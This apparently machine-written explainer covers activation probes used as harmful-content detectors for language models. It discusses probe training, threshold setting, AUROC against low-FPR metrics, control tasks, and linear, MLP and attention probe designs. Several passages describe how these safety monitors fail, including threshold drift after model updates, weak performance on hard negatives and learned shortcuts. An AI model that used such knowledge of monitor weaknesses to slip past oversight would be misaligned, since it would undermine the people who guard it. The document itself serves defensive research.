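# How expressive should an activation probe be when it is used to detect content?

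## What is an activation probe, and how does it serve as a classifier?

An activation probe is a small classifier whose input is the internal states of a larger neural network. For a language model, researchers train the probe to answer one question about the text the model is processing, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack, without changing the model. Researchers first used probes to study what neural networks represent. More recently, developers such as Google and Anthropic have used them as safeguards, which must find a few harmful requests among a very large number of harmless ones.

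The simplest probes compute a weighted sum of the activations. More elaborate ones contain a small neural network, or a mechanism that weights some words of the text more than others. A probe's expressiveness, also called its capacity, is the range of functions it can represent, and researchers who study models have usually kept it low. Whether low expressiveness suits a detector depends largely on which errors matter in use, and the most common summary score for classifiers measures those errors poorly.

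### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to every token's vector, drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens, so the word "shell" gets a different vector in a text about beaches than in a text about servers. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer.

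Even a small model produces many activations. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per activation (Llorente-Saguer, 2026, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*), so a 500-token prompt produces 8,000 activations, or about 16 million numbers. A probe may use all of these activations or only those from a single layer. The set of tokens and layers it uses is its span.

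Activations contain information about harm even when no one has trained the model to refuse requests. Llorente-Saguer fitted linear probes, which classify using a weighted sum of activations, to 12 small models. The probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost equally well in models that had only been pretrained, in instruction-trained models, and in versions that other people had altered to remove the tendency to refuse.

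### Training a probe and setting its threshold

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper on detecting requests for cyberattacks, set out the standard procedure. They start from a collection of texts, each with a label ℓ that is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. They run every text through the language model, whose weights stay frozen, and record the activation of each token at one layer near the middle of the stack. The probe is a function *f* with adjustable parameters that turns this record into a single number *z*. Since texts differ in length, *f* has to include a pooling rule, which combines the scores or activations of many tokens into one score for the whole text. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then maps *z* to a value *p* between 0 and 1, which serves as the estimated probability that the text is harmful.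 Training adjusts *f* so as to minimise the binary cross-entropy loss, summed over all the texts:

loss = −[ℓ · ln *p* + (1 − ℓ) · ln(1 − *p*)]

A harmful text with *p* = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total loss, and one with *p* = 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes dominate the sum. The optimiser changes only the probe's parameters. A linear probe on one layer of Llama-3.2-1B has 2,049 parameters, one weight per entry of the activation plus a constant, while the model has roughly a billion. Simple and expressive probes differ only in the choice of *f*, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

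A probe can lower its training loss by using any difference between the two sets of texts, relevant or not. Llorente-Saguer took harmful training prompts from a collection in which every prompt ended in a full stop, and harmless ones from a collection in which almost none did. Punctuation alone separated the two sets nearly perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer had to strip it out before fitting any probe.

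To turn scores into decisions, the developer picks a threshold and flags every text whose score exceeds it. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms, whatever classifier produced the score. In *CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for cybersecurity, lowering the threshold of a fast screening classifier from 0.3 to 0.2 raised the share of harmful requests it caught from 88.9% to 95.5%, but also raised the share of harmless requests it flagged from 6.7% to 16.2%.

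Developers balance false alarms against missed attacks in different ways. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates on validation data, which they keep separate from the training texts. The weights are 50 for false alarms on everyday traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives, which are harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how a well-known data breach happened. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic mostly fix the rate of false alarms in advance. They set the threshold so that the classifier refuses 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measure how many attacks get through.

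### From diagnostic to safeguard

The linear probe goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. At each layer of an image classification network, they trained a linear classifier to predict the image's category from that layer's features alone. They compared these probes to thermometers placed throughout the network to take readings without affecting what they measure. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, probe error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, dropping at almost every step.

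Alain and Bengio explain this pattern by saying that the network gradually rearranges information about the image until a linear classifier can use it. Later layers cannot contain any information about the image that the earlier layers lacked. A probe's error therefore measures how accessible a piece of information is at a given layer, not whether it is present.

Alain and Bengio also used probes to find faults. They built a deliberately over-deep network of 128 layers, with a connection that let signals bypass the first half. The network trained successfully by the usual measure, but probes showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal. Colleagues had suggested probes with several layers, but Alain and Bengio thought these premature, partly because training a linear probe is a convex problem, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a false minimum as it can with a multi-layer probe.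 Their tip to save the network's features to disk and train probes on the saved copy has also lasted. This works because the network doesn't change, and for ResNet-50 it meant training on 6,000 images a second instead of 100.

As Alain and Bengio pointed out, the labels need not come from the network's own task. Training a probe with the labels "harmful" and "harmless" instead of image categories produces a detector. The main alternative is an external classifier, a separate language model fine-tuned or prompted to judge the text. An external classifier has to run every token through its own layers, whereas a probe uses activations the guarded model has already computed, so the only added work is running the probe. In Llorente-Saguer's measurements, this took about 4 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 50 to 90 for external classifiers. The probe has this advantage only when the guarded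 model has to process the text anyway. A probe is also specific to the model it was trained on, since another model's activations have different meanings and often a different length.

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained linear probes on an Anthropic model to recognise attempts to obtain instructions for biological weapons (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). That December, Anthropic tested a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic in a shadow deployment, meaning that the classifier's outputs did not reach users. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that the probe scored every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to an external classifier, and that the combined system flagged 0.05% of queries. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

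### Measures of error

A detector can fail by missing a harmful text or by flagging a harmless one. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful texts it flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share it misses. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts it flags. All three depend on the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold.

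AUROC, the area under this curve, summarizes the curve in one number that doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every harmful text above every harmless text has an AUROC of 1.

TPR at 1% FPR is a single point on the curve. The tester raises the threshold until only 1% of harmless texts score above it, then measures the share of harmful texts that still do. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues prefer log-space AUROC to TPR at one fixed FPR because they considered a single point too noisy. Log-space AUROC is also an area under the curve, but it puts FPR on a logarithmic scale and, in their case, covers only the range from 0.1% to 10%. On that scale, the range from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the range from 1% to 10%. On a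 linear scale, everything below 1% FPR takes up one hundredth of the width, so a detector that caught nothing there would lose at most 0.01 of AUROC.

### Why AUROC misleads when harm is rare

Performance at low FPR matters because harmful requests are a tiny part of real traffic. For example, if a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges and 100 are harmful, a detector with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 1% catches 50 of the harmful exchanges and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so about one flag in 200 is correct. With the same TPR and an FPR of 0.1%, there are about 1,000 false alarms and one flag in 21 is correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the FPR would have to be near 0.005%.

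If the system refuses whatever the detector flags, each false alarm leaves someone's harmless question unanswered. Anthropic reports in *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a plain-language account of its safeguards, that its earlier classifiers raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38%, which would be 3,800 people in the example.

Two detectors can have the same AUROC but perform very differently under these conditions. Suppose detector A scores 98 of the 100 harmful exchanges above every harmless one, and the other two below all of them. Detector B scores every harmful exchange below the top 2% of harmless exchanges and above the other 98%. Both have an AUROC of 0.98. Detector A can catch 98 harmful exchanges with no false alarms, whereas detector B catches none until its threshold is low enough to flag about 20,000 harmless exchanges. Log-space AUROC over false positive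 rates from 0.1% to 10%, scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1, is 0.98 for A and about 0.35 for B.

Real detectors show the same effect less extremely in Llorente-Saguer's April 2026 study, which fitted linear probes on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The test set had 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts, 250 of which were hard negatives from the XSTest benchmark. Llorente-Saguer ran the same test on four published detectors: Latent Guard, which is also an activation probe, and the external classifiers WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters each.

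| Detector | Type | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | external classifier | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Llama Guard 3 | external classifier | 0.994 | 0.932 |
| Llorente-Saguer's probe (mean over 12 models) | linear probe | 0.982 | 0.797 |
| Latent Guard | activation probe | 0.959 | 0.576 |
| ShieldGemma | external classifier | 0.939 | 0.304 |

All five AUROC values lie within 0.06 of each other, and any of them might look good. If the rates carried over to the example, WildGuard would catch nearly all of the 100 harmful exchanges and ShieldGemma about 30, each with 10,000 false alarms. Two versions of the same probe can also have similar AUROC but differ more in TPR at 1% FPR. When Llorente-Saguer used a simpler method to fit the weights, taking the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activations, AUROC fell only from 0.982 to 0.975, but TPR at 1% FPR fell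 from 0.797 to 0.706.

Both measures rank the detectors in the table in the same order, so AUROC still works as a rough ranking. But it hides the size of the differences and can misorder detectors that perform similarly. On the instruction-trained Llama-3.2-1B, a probe that scored texts by an angle between vectors had a slightly higher AUROC than the weighted-sum probe (0.989 against 0.988) but a lower TPR at 1% FPR (0.809 against 0.857), although differences that small are within the study's margin of error.

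AUROC also doesn't show when a threshold has gone out of date. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the thresholds of linear probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying language model without changing the probes or thresholds. In the worst case, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which in the example means about 151,000 false alarms instead of the 10,000 the developer expects. Across their 18 main test cases, AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. If an update raises all the scores by the same amount, the texts keep the same ranking and AUROC stays the same, but more harmless texts score above the threshold. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the FPR back to its target in all nine cases of the study's first phase.

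One weakness of measures at low FPR is that they need many harmless test prompts to be precise. With 750 such prompts, an FPR of 1% corresponds to seven or eight of them, so the estimate depends on how those few score. For one version of the model Qwen2.5, Llorente-Saguer's 95% confidence interval for TPR at 1% FPR is 0.455 to 0.840, while the interval for AUROC is 0.975 to 0.986. An FPR of 0.1% would correspond to less than one of the 750 prompts, and a tester would need 10,000 to expect ten false alarms at that rate.

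The choice of harmless texts matters as much as their number. ShieldGemma's TPR at 1% FPR was between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the source of the harmful prompts, when the harmless set was general instructions, but between 0.15 and 0.31 when it was the XSTest hard negatives. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes as risk detectors, also found that a low rate of false blocking on one benchmark did not carry over to legitimate requests on the same topics as harmful ones. An FPR measured on general chat is therefore a poor guide to the FPR among security engineers or biologists, whose ordinary questions often look like hard negatives.

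## Why is simplicity a virtue when a probe explains and optional when it detects?

Researchers who study language models and developers who build safeguards train probes the same way but use the results differently. Researchers treat a probe's accuracy as evidence about the language model, while developers want to catch harmful texts without flagging harmless ones and use the language model only to supply the probe's input. Extra expressiveness can therefore weaken the researchers' evidence while improving the developers' detector.

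### What researchers infer from an accurate probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, sets out the usual argument. A researcher records a model's activations for many words and trains a classifier to predict a property of each word, such as its part of speech, from the activations alone. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the researcher concludes that the activations encode the property. If it does badly, the researcher often concludes that the property is missing or that the model stores it in an unusable form.

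A probe's high accuracy may not show what the language model has learned, because the probe also learns from the labelled examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve everything in the text, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. In the extreme case, a probe as large as the language model could read the words off the first layer and work out the grammar by itself. The researcher would then learn nothing about the language model from the probe's high accuracy.

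Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion. The bytes of the image file, printed as hexadecimal digits, contain at least as much information as the picture, but a person can quickly spot the lion only in the picture. A linear probe can't do much processing of its own, so it succeeds mainly where the network has already put the information in a form that is easy to use.

But even a linear probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. Alain and Bengio also put linear probes on a handwritten-digit classifier before training it, and its random layers alone cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

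### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang compare a real task with a control task, which the language model cannot have learned. Their real task was to label each word in English newspaper text with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "shell" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can get these tags right only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

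The probes were trained on activations from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. The figures below are percentages. "Hidden units" are the intermediate values that an MLP probe computes between the activation and its output.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

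The three probes are practically tied on the real tags. But the large MLP does almost as well on random tags, so a researcher can't tell how much of its 97.3% comes from ELMo and how much from memorising words. The linear probe's 97.2% is better evidence, although it also memorises a good deal, scoring 71.2% on random tags. Shrinking the MLP to 10 hidden units removed much of the memorisation and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, a common restraint that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training, did not reliably help.

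The large MLP also often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detected "looks plural" and "is a name" separately and combined them itself. A researcher who trusted this probe might conclude that ELMo had combined them.

Simple probes can also miss information. In finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, an MLP got 92.3% right and the simplest probe for word pairs got 89.0%. Hewitt and Liang conclude that ELMo encodes some information about sentence structure that the simpler probe cannot extract. Yet the same MLP did slightly better on the control task than on the real one, so its extra accuracy is hard to interpret.

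Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a standard check on probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts this check to activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning, where a probe could score well just by recognising an activation's position in the reasoning. The control probes train on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with AUROC higher by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other.

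Carrying the method over to detectors raises two problems. First, Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build one for a whole sentence. "Harmful request" is a property of a whole text, and most texts occur only once, so the probe has nothing to memorise in the same way. Second, the method assumes that the probe alone produces the accuracy on random tags. If so, the probe should do equally well on any activations, but Hewitt and Liang's own linear probe got 71.2% of random tags right on ELMo's first layer and only about 65% on its second, where word identity is probably harder to read off. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. It scored 74.48% on random tags and was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite.

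### The case for the most accurate probe

Some researchers reject the preference for simple probes even for studying models. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, which is the number of bits by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. If T is the label and R the activation, then

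I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average cross-entropy loss, measured in bits on a large enough sample, is never below it. Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the bound gets tighter as the probe gets better.

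Pimentel and colleagues estimated the entropy of English part-of-speech tags, H(T), at 3.61 bits. Their best MLP probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's activations contain at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.50 bits would have given a lower bound of only 3.11 bits, which is also valid but less informative. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, whatever its size, and there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding it. Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which they consider part of knowing a language.

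They accept an awkward consequence of their argument, that the amount of information about grammar in a model's activations can't distinguish a good language model from a useless one. A model computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much, and this can be true even of an untrained network.

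Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend studying how easily a probe can extract information, and concede that many researchers who prefer simple probes had this in mind. They add that a probe's layer count is a poor measure of ease, because an MLP with one hidden layer can represent practically any function if it has enough hidden units.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a way to measure ease of extraction. They calculate how many bits a sender would need to transmit the labels to someone who has only the activations, including the bits needed to transmit the probe. The researcher can use a large probe, but any complexity it needs adds to the total. On ELMo's first layer, an MLP's accuracy was fairly close on real and random tags, at 97.5% and 91.9%, but the description lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits.

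Most of the dispute is settled by separating whether information is present from whether the model has made it easy to use. Testing for presence gives no reason to limit the probe, but for a language model the answer is nearly always yes. To test ease of use, researchers have to limit the probe's expressiveness or penalize it. Simplicity is a virtue in explanatory work because researchers usually care about ease of use.

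### The detector's cost formula

A developer compares detectors by what their mistakes cost. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the standard formula for the expected cost of a classifier's errors. Language models are expensive to run, so a developer choosing between probes and external classifiers should add a term for computing cost:

expected cost per exchange = prevalence × FNR × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × FPR × cost of a false alarm + computing cost

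Prevalence is the share of exchanges that are harmful. The developer can measure or choose every term in the formula without knowing how the language model works, and no term depends on whether the model or the probe computed the signal. If an MLP succeeds by memorising which words tend to appear in harmful requests, its errors count the same as those of a probe that reads a signal the model has already computed. The formula also leaves out selectivity, though a low selectivity score would worry a researcher.

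Take the earlier example of a service with 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and suppose that a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms. In this invented comparison, a linear probe and an MLP both have an FPR of 0.1%, so each raises about 1,000 false alarms. The linear probe catches 60 harmful exchanges and misses 40, so its errors are as bad as 40 × 500 + 1,000 = 21,000 false alarms. The MLP catches 70 and misses 30, so its errors are as bad as 30 × 500 + 1,000 = 16,000 false alarms. The developer should choose the MLP if the extra computing for a million exchanges is less of a burden than 5,000 false alarms.

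The formula also gives the increase in detections needed to justify a higher FPR. In the example, raising the FPR by one percentage point adds about 10,000 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if the detector catches at least 20 more of the 100 harmful exchanges. Kramár and colleagues weight false alarms on everyday traffic most heavily. Provost and Fawcett show that the best classifier can change with this tradeoff, so the best probe for one service may not be the best for another that has different traffic or weights the errors differently.

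Prevalence has to be estimated from real traffic. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026), a statistics paper, warns against using the proportions in the test sample instead. Test sets for harmful content are often about half harmful. A developer who put 50% into the formula with the same costs would accept an extra point of FPR for 0.002 points of TPR and end up flagging nearly everything.

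Accuracy, the usual measure in explanatory work, is a bad guide for detection. Provost and Fawcett note that when harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, a rule that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

### An example: when a linear probe can't detect the label

The clearest case for a more expressive probe is a label that depends on a combination of features. Suppose a developer wants to detect requests that would weaken a computer's security, and the activations at some layer encode two features of each request, each in its own direction. Feature *a* is 1 if the user wants to turn something off and 0 if they want to turn it on. Feature *b* is 1 if that thing is malicious software and 0 if it is a protection such as antivirus software. A request is harmful when exactly one of the features is 1, a pattern called exclusive or (XOR).

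| Request | *a* | *b* | Harmful? | MLP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the antivirus | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| Turn off the antivirus | 1 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| Turn on the malware | 0 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| Turn off the malware | 1 | 1 | no | 0 |

A linear probe's score is *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c*, where *w*₁, *w*₂ and *c* are numbers it learns in training. The two harmful requests score *w*₁ + *c* and *w*₂ + *c*, for a total of *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c*. The two harmless requests score *c* and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *c*, which gives the same total. So harmful and harmless requests have the same average score whatever the weights are, and no threshold can separate them.

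If the four requests are equally common, every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, the same as guessing. Training with cross-entropy loss sets both weights to zero and gives every request a probability of 0.5. A developer could pick weights by hand that classify three of the four correctly, for example by flagging everything except "turn on the antivirus", but that probe would flag half of the harmless requests.

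An MLP with two hidden units solves the problem. The units compute *h*₁ = max(0, *a* + *b*) and *h*₂ = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), and the score is *h*₁ − 2*h*₂, which gives the last column of the table. The second unit is zero unless both features are present, in which case its term cancels the first.

A researcher should conclude that the activations at this layer encode the action and the object, since a linear probe for either feature would succeed, but not that the model represents "weakens security" there, because the MLP probe combined the two features. Pimentel and colleagues would add that the activations already contained the information about the label. The label carries one bit, the MLP probe recovers all of it, and the linear probe gives a lower bound of zero bits on that information.

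The developer should use the MLP or look for a better layer. Each layer of a language model can also combine features, so if a later layer has a direction for "weakens security", a linear probe on that layer will work as well as the MLP.

Real labels are rarely as extreme as XOR. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, found that straight boundaries could separate part-of-speech tags in the activations of four out of five language models. In the fifth, RoBERTa-large, the 17 tags broke up into 1,487 clusters, so a perfect boundary had to be nonlinear, but a linear classifier still fitted 99.97% of the training examples. The XOR example proves that an MLP can be necessary, but only measurements on actual content can show how often it is.

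### Four practical reasons to keep a detector simple

Even without the explanatory argument, a developer has four reasons to prefer a simple probe: it may work better with few labelled positives, hold up better under distribution shift, use less compute and be easier to audit. These are predictions about how the probe will perform or what it will take to run, so the developer can test them.

Harmful examples are often scarce, and *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that larger probes need more training data. On Llama-3.2-1B, an MLP probe with 100 hidden units has 205,001 parameters, while the linear probe has 2,049. Parameter counts alone don't show which probe will work better on new texts. Neither does a perfect training score, because with 200 training texts even the linear probe can usually fit any labels, including random ones. It is more useful to train both on growing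 numbers of harmful examples and compare their TPR at a fixed FPR on texts neither has seen. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for 1,000 passes over the data and saw little or no overfitting on validation data.

Distribution shift is the reason closest to the researchers' worry. A more expressive probe can exploit more of the accidental differences between harmful and harmless training texts, such as the full stops mentioned earlier, and these may disappear in real traffic. An ordinary held-out sample contains the same accidents, so it won't reveal the problem. Kramár and colleagues test for it by making every test set differ in some way from the training and validation data, for example by using much longer inputs. If the more expressive probe still does better on such sets, the developer has no reason to give it up.

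The MLP has 205,001 parameters, about 100 times as many as the linear probe, but only about 0.02% as many as a model with a billion. For most services the extra computation will be too small to matter, and the developer can check by timing both probes.

Ease of audit is harder to measure. A linear probe's score is a sum, so a reviewer can calculate exactly how much each direction in the activation contributed. If one direction turns out to encode punctuation, the reviewer can remove its contribution from any score. In an MLP probe, the effect of one direction depends on the others. This difference matters less when the MLP probe scores each token separately and averages the results, as one of Kramár and colleagues' baselines does, because a reviewer can still see which words raised the score. A developer could measure the difference by planting a known shortcut in the training data and counting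 how often reviewers find it in each kind of probe.

None of these reasons favours linear probes in principle. If an MLP detects better with the available data, still does so on unfamiliar inputs, needs about the same compute to run and is no harder to check, the developer has no remaining reason to use a linear probe.

### What a good detector doesn't prove about the model

A detector's accuracy shows that the model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests in a way the probe can use. This doesn't support the claim that the model "knows" which requests are harmful, even if the probe is linear, because the model may not use that difference.

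Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the models only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with any decision. The researchers then trained a probe, an MLP with 200 hidden units, to tell past from present tense in new sentences. In one design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, against 82.9% for a model trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, where guessing would give 50%. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. In a related experiment where the models started from random vectors, the same design reached only about 61%.

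Something similar may happen with harmful content. Text about attacks uses different words from text about cooking, and a model that has learned to predict text will compute different activations for the two whether or not it acts on the difference. In the altered models that Llorente-Saguer probed, the activations still differed for harmful requests, although the models no longer tended to refuse them.

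To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations by repeatedly training linear probes and deleting the directions the probes relied on. They then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. How well a probe could detect a property did not predict how much removing that property worsened BERT's predictions.

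Other experiments of this kind have found that models do use what a probe detects. Belinkov describes a study in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations. The model was then better at making verbs agree with their subjects.

Deletion experiments can also make it look as if a model doesn't use information that it does use. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) deleted the directions that encoded the correct answer from models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and their performance hardly changed. This is probably because the models store the same information in many directions and the method deleted only some of them. So if a developer deletes the direction a harm detector relies on and the model keeps refusing the same requests, the model may still be using what the detector found.

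## How do linear, MLP and attention probes turn activations into a score?

A probe reduces thousands of activations to one score, and designers can make it more expressive in three ways. The probe can apply a nonlinear function to each token's activation before scoring it. It can learn how much weight to give each token instead of weighting them all equally. It can also use activations from several layers instead of one. These choices are largely independent. For example, a probe can score each token linearly and still learn the token weights, and a probe that uses every layer can still be a plain weighted sum.

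In the formulas below, a text has *n* tokens, and *x*ⱼ is the activation of token *j* at one layer, a vector with *d* entries. The product *w* · *x* is the sum of the entries of *x*, weighted by the entries of *w*. The sigmoid function turns the score *z* into a probability. Parameter counts are for *d* = 2,048, as in Llama-3.2-1B.

### Linear probes and mean pooling

The simplest detector scores every token with the same weighted sum and averages the scores:

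*z* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ (*w* · *x*ⱼ) + *b*

A linear probe has *d* + 1 parameters. Averaging the activations and scoring the average gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use this to train on one vector per text, so a 10,000-token text takes up no more space in the training data than a sentence.

A probe could also skip pooling and score only the last token, since each activation contains information about the tokens before it. However, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of probes on models that make forecasts, explains that pooling across the text can recover a signal that no single position retains, because the model compresses and filters what it carries forward.

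### MLP probes and nonlinearity within a token

An MLP probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network:

*z* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ MLP(*x*ⱼ) + *b*, where MLP(*x*) = *A*₁ · ReLU(*A*₂ · *x*)

The matrix *A*₂, which holds almost all of the probe's parameters, computes several weighted sums of the activation, one per hidden unit. ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, which lets the probe respond to a combination of features in one activation, as in the antivirus example. *A*₁ then computes a weighted sum of the results.

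For a linear probe, it doesn't matter whether pooling comes before or after scoring, but for an MLP probe it does. In the antivirus example, a token is harmful if exactly one of the features *a* and *b* is 1. Suppose two texts have two tokens each.

| Text | First token (*a*, *b*) | Second token (*a*, *b*) | Average activation | MLP on each token, then average | Average, then MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
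| P (harmless) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 |
| Q (harmful) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |

A probe that averages a text's activations before scoring them gives the same score to any two texts with the same average, however large its network. Running the MLP on each token first, as Kramár and colleagues do, avoids this, but training then requires every token's activation instead of one average per text.

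### Attention probes and learned pooling

An attention probe learns two sets of weights. The query *q* determines how much each token counts, and the value weights *v* determine which way it pushes the score:

*α*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *x*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*q* · *x*ₖ)

*z* = Σⱼ *α*ⱼ (*v* · *x*ⱼ) + *b*

The number *q* · *x*ⱼ is the token's attention logit. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. Together, these two steps are called softmax. If *q* is all zeros, every token gets the weight 1/*n* and the probe becomes a mean-pooled linear probe, so an attention probe can represent any mean-pooled linear probe. This version of the attention probe has 4,097 parameters. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses it, without the constant, to detect conversations in which the model's answer could have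 serious consequences.

Learned pooling doesn't add nonlinearity within a token. In a one-token text the token's weight is always 1, so the score is a plain weighted sum and the probe fails on the antivirus example just as a linear probe does. When a text has several tokens, the weights multiply the values, and the probe can separate some texts that a linear probe can't. With *q* = (1, 1), *v* = (−1, −1) and no constant, text P scores −1.76 and the harmful text, Q, scores −1, so Q ranks higher.

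Kramár and colleagues combine both kinds of expressiveness. They first pass each activation through an MLP, *y*ⱼ = MLP(*x*ⱼ), and then use several attention heads, each with its own query and value weights:

*z* = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(*q*ₕ · *y*ⱼ) (*v*ₕ · *y*ⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(*q*ₕ · *y*ⱼ) ] + *b*

One head can give most of its weight to tokens that name a target while another focuses on tokens that describe a method, and the score adds up their results. The MLP in this probe has two layers of width 100, and the attention designs have 10 heads by default. At *d* = 2,048, the probe has about 217,000 parameters. Only 2,000 of these are in the heads, because each head works on the MLP's 100 outputs instead of the 2,048 original activation values. Both this paper and McKenzie and colleagues call their design an attention probe, but this one is about 50 times as large, so a result for one is weak evidence about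 the other.

Kramár and colleagues point out that an attention probe can process each new token without recomputing all its weights, even though the weights must add up to 1. For each head, the system keeps running totals of the numerator and denominator of the fraction above and adds the new token's terms to them. The total work therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text. This works only if the query is the same for every token.

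### Pooling rules for short harmful passages

In a long text, a harmful passage may be a tiny share of the tokens, so the average mostly reflects the harmless ones. Several pooling rules address this. In the table, *s*ⱼ is a linear probe's score for token *j*.

| Pooling rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Softmax | Σⱼ *α*ⱼ *s*ⱼ, with *α*ⱼ proportional to exp(*s*ⱼ / *φ*) |
| Exponential moving average (EMA) | the highest value of *e*ⱼ = *α* *s*ⱼ + (1 − *α*) *e*ⱼ₋₁, with *e*₀ = 0 |
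| Maximum of rolling means | the highest average of *s*ⱼ over any *T* consecutive tokens |
| MultiMax | Σₕ maxⱼ (*v*ₕ · *y*ⱼ) |
| Rolling attention | the highest attention-weighted average over any 10 consecutive tokens |

The softmax rule gives high-scoring tokens more weight. It is an attention probe whose query is tied to its value weights (*q* = *w*/*φ* and *v* = *w*), so it has no more parameters than a linear probe. As the temperature *φ* approaches zero, the result approaches the maximum token score, and as *φ* grows, it approaches the mean. McKenzie and colleagues use a temperature of 5.

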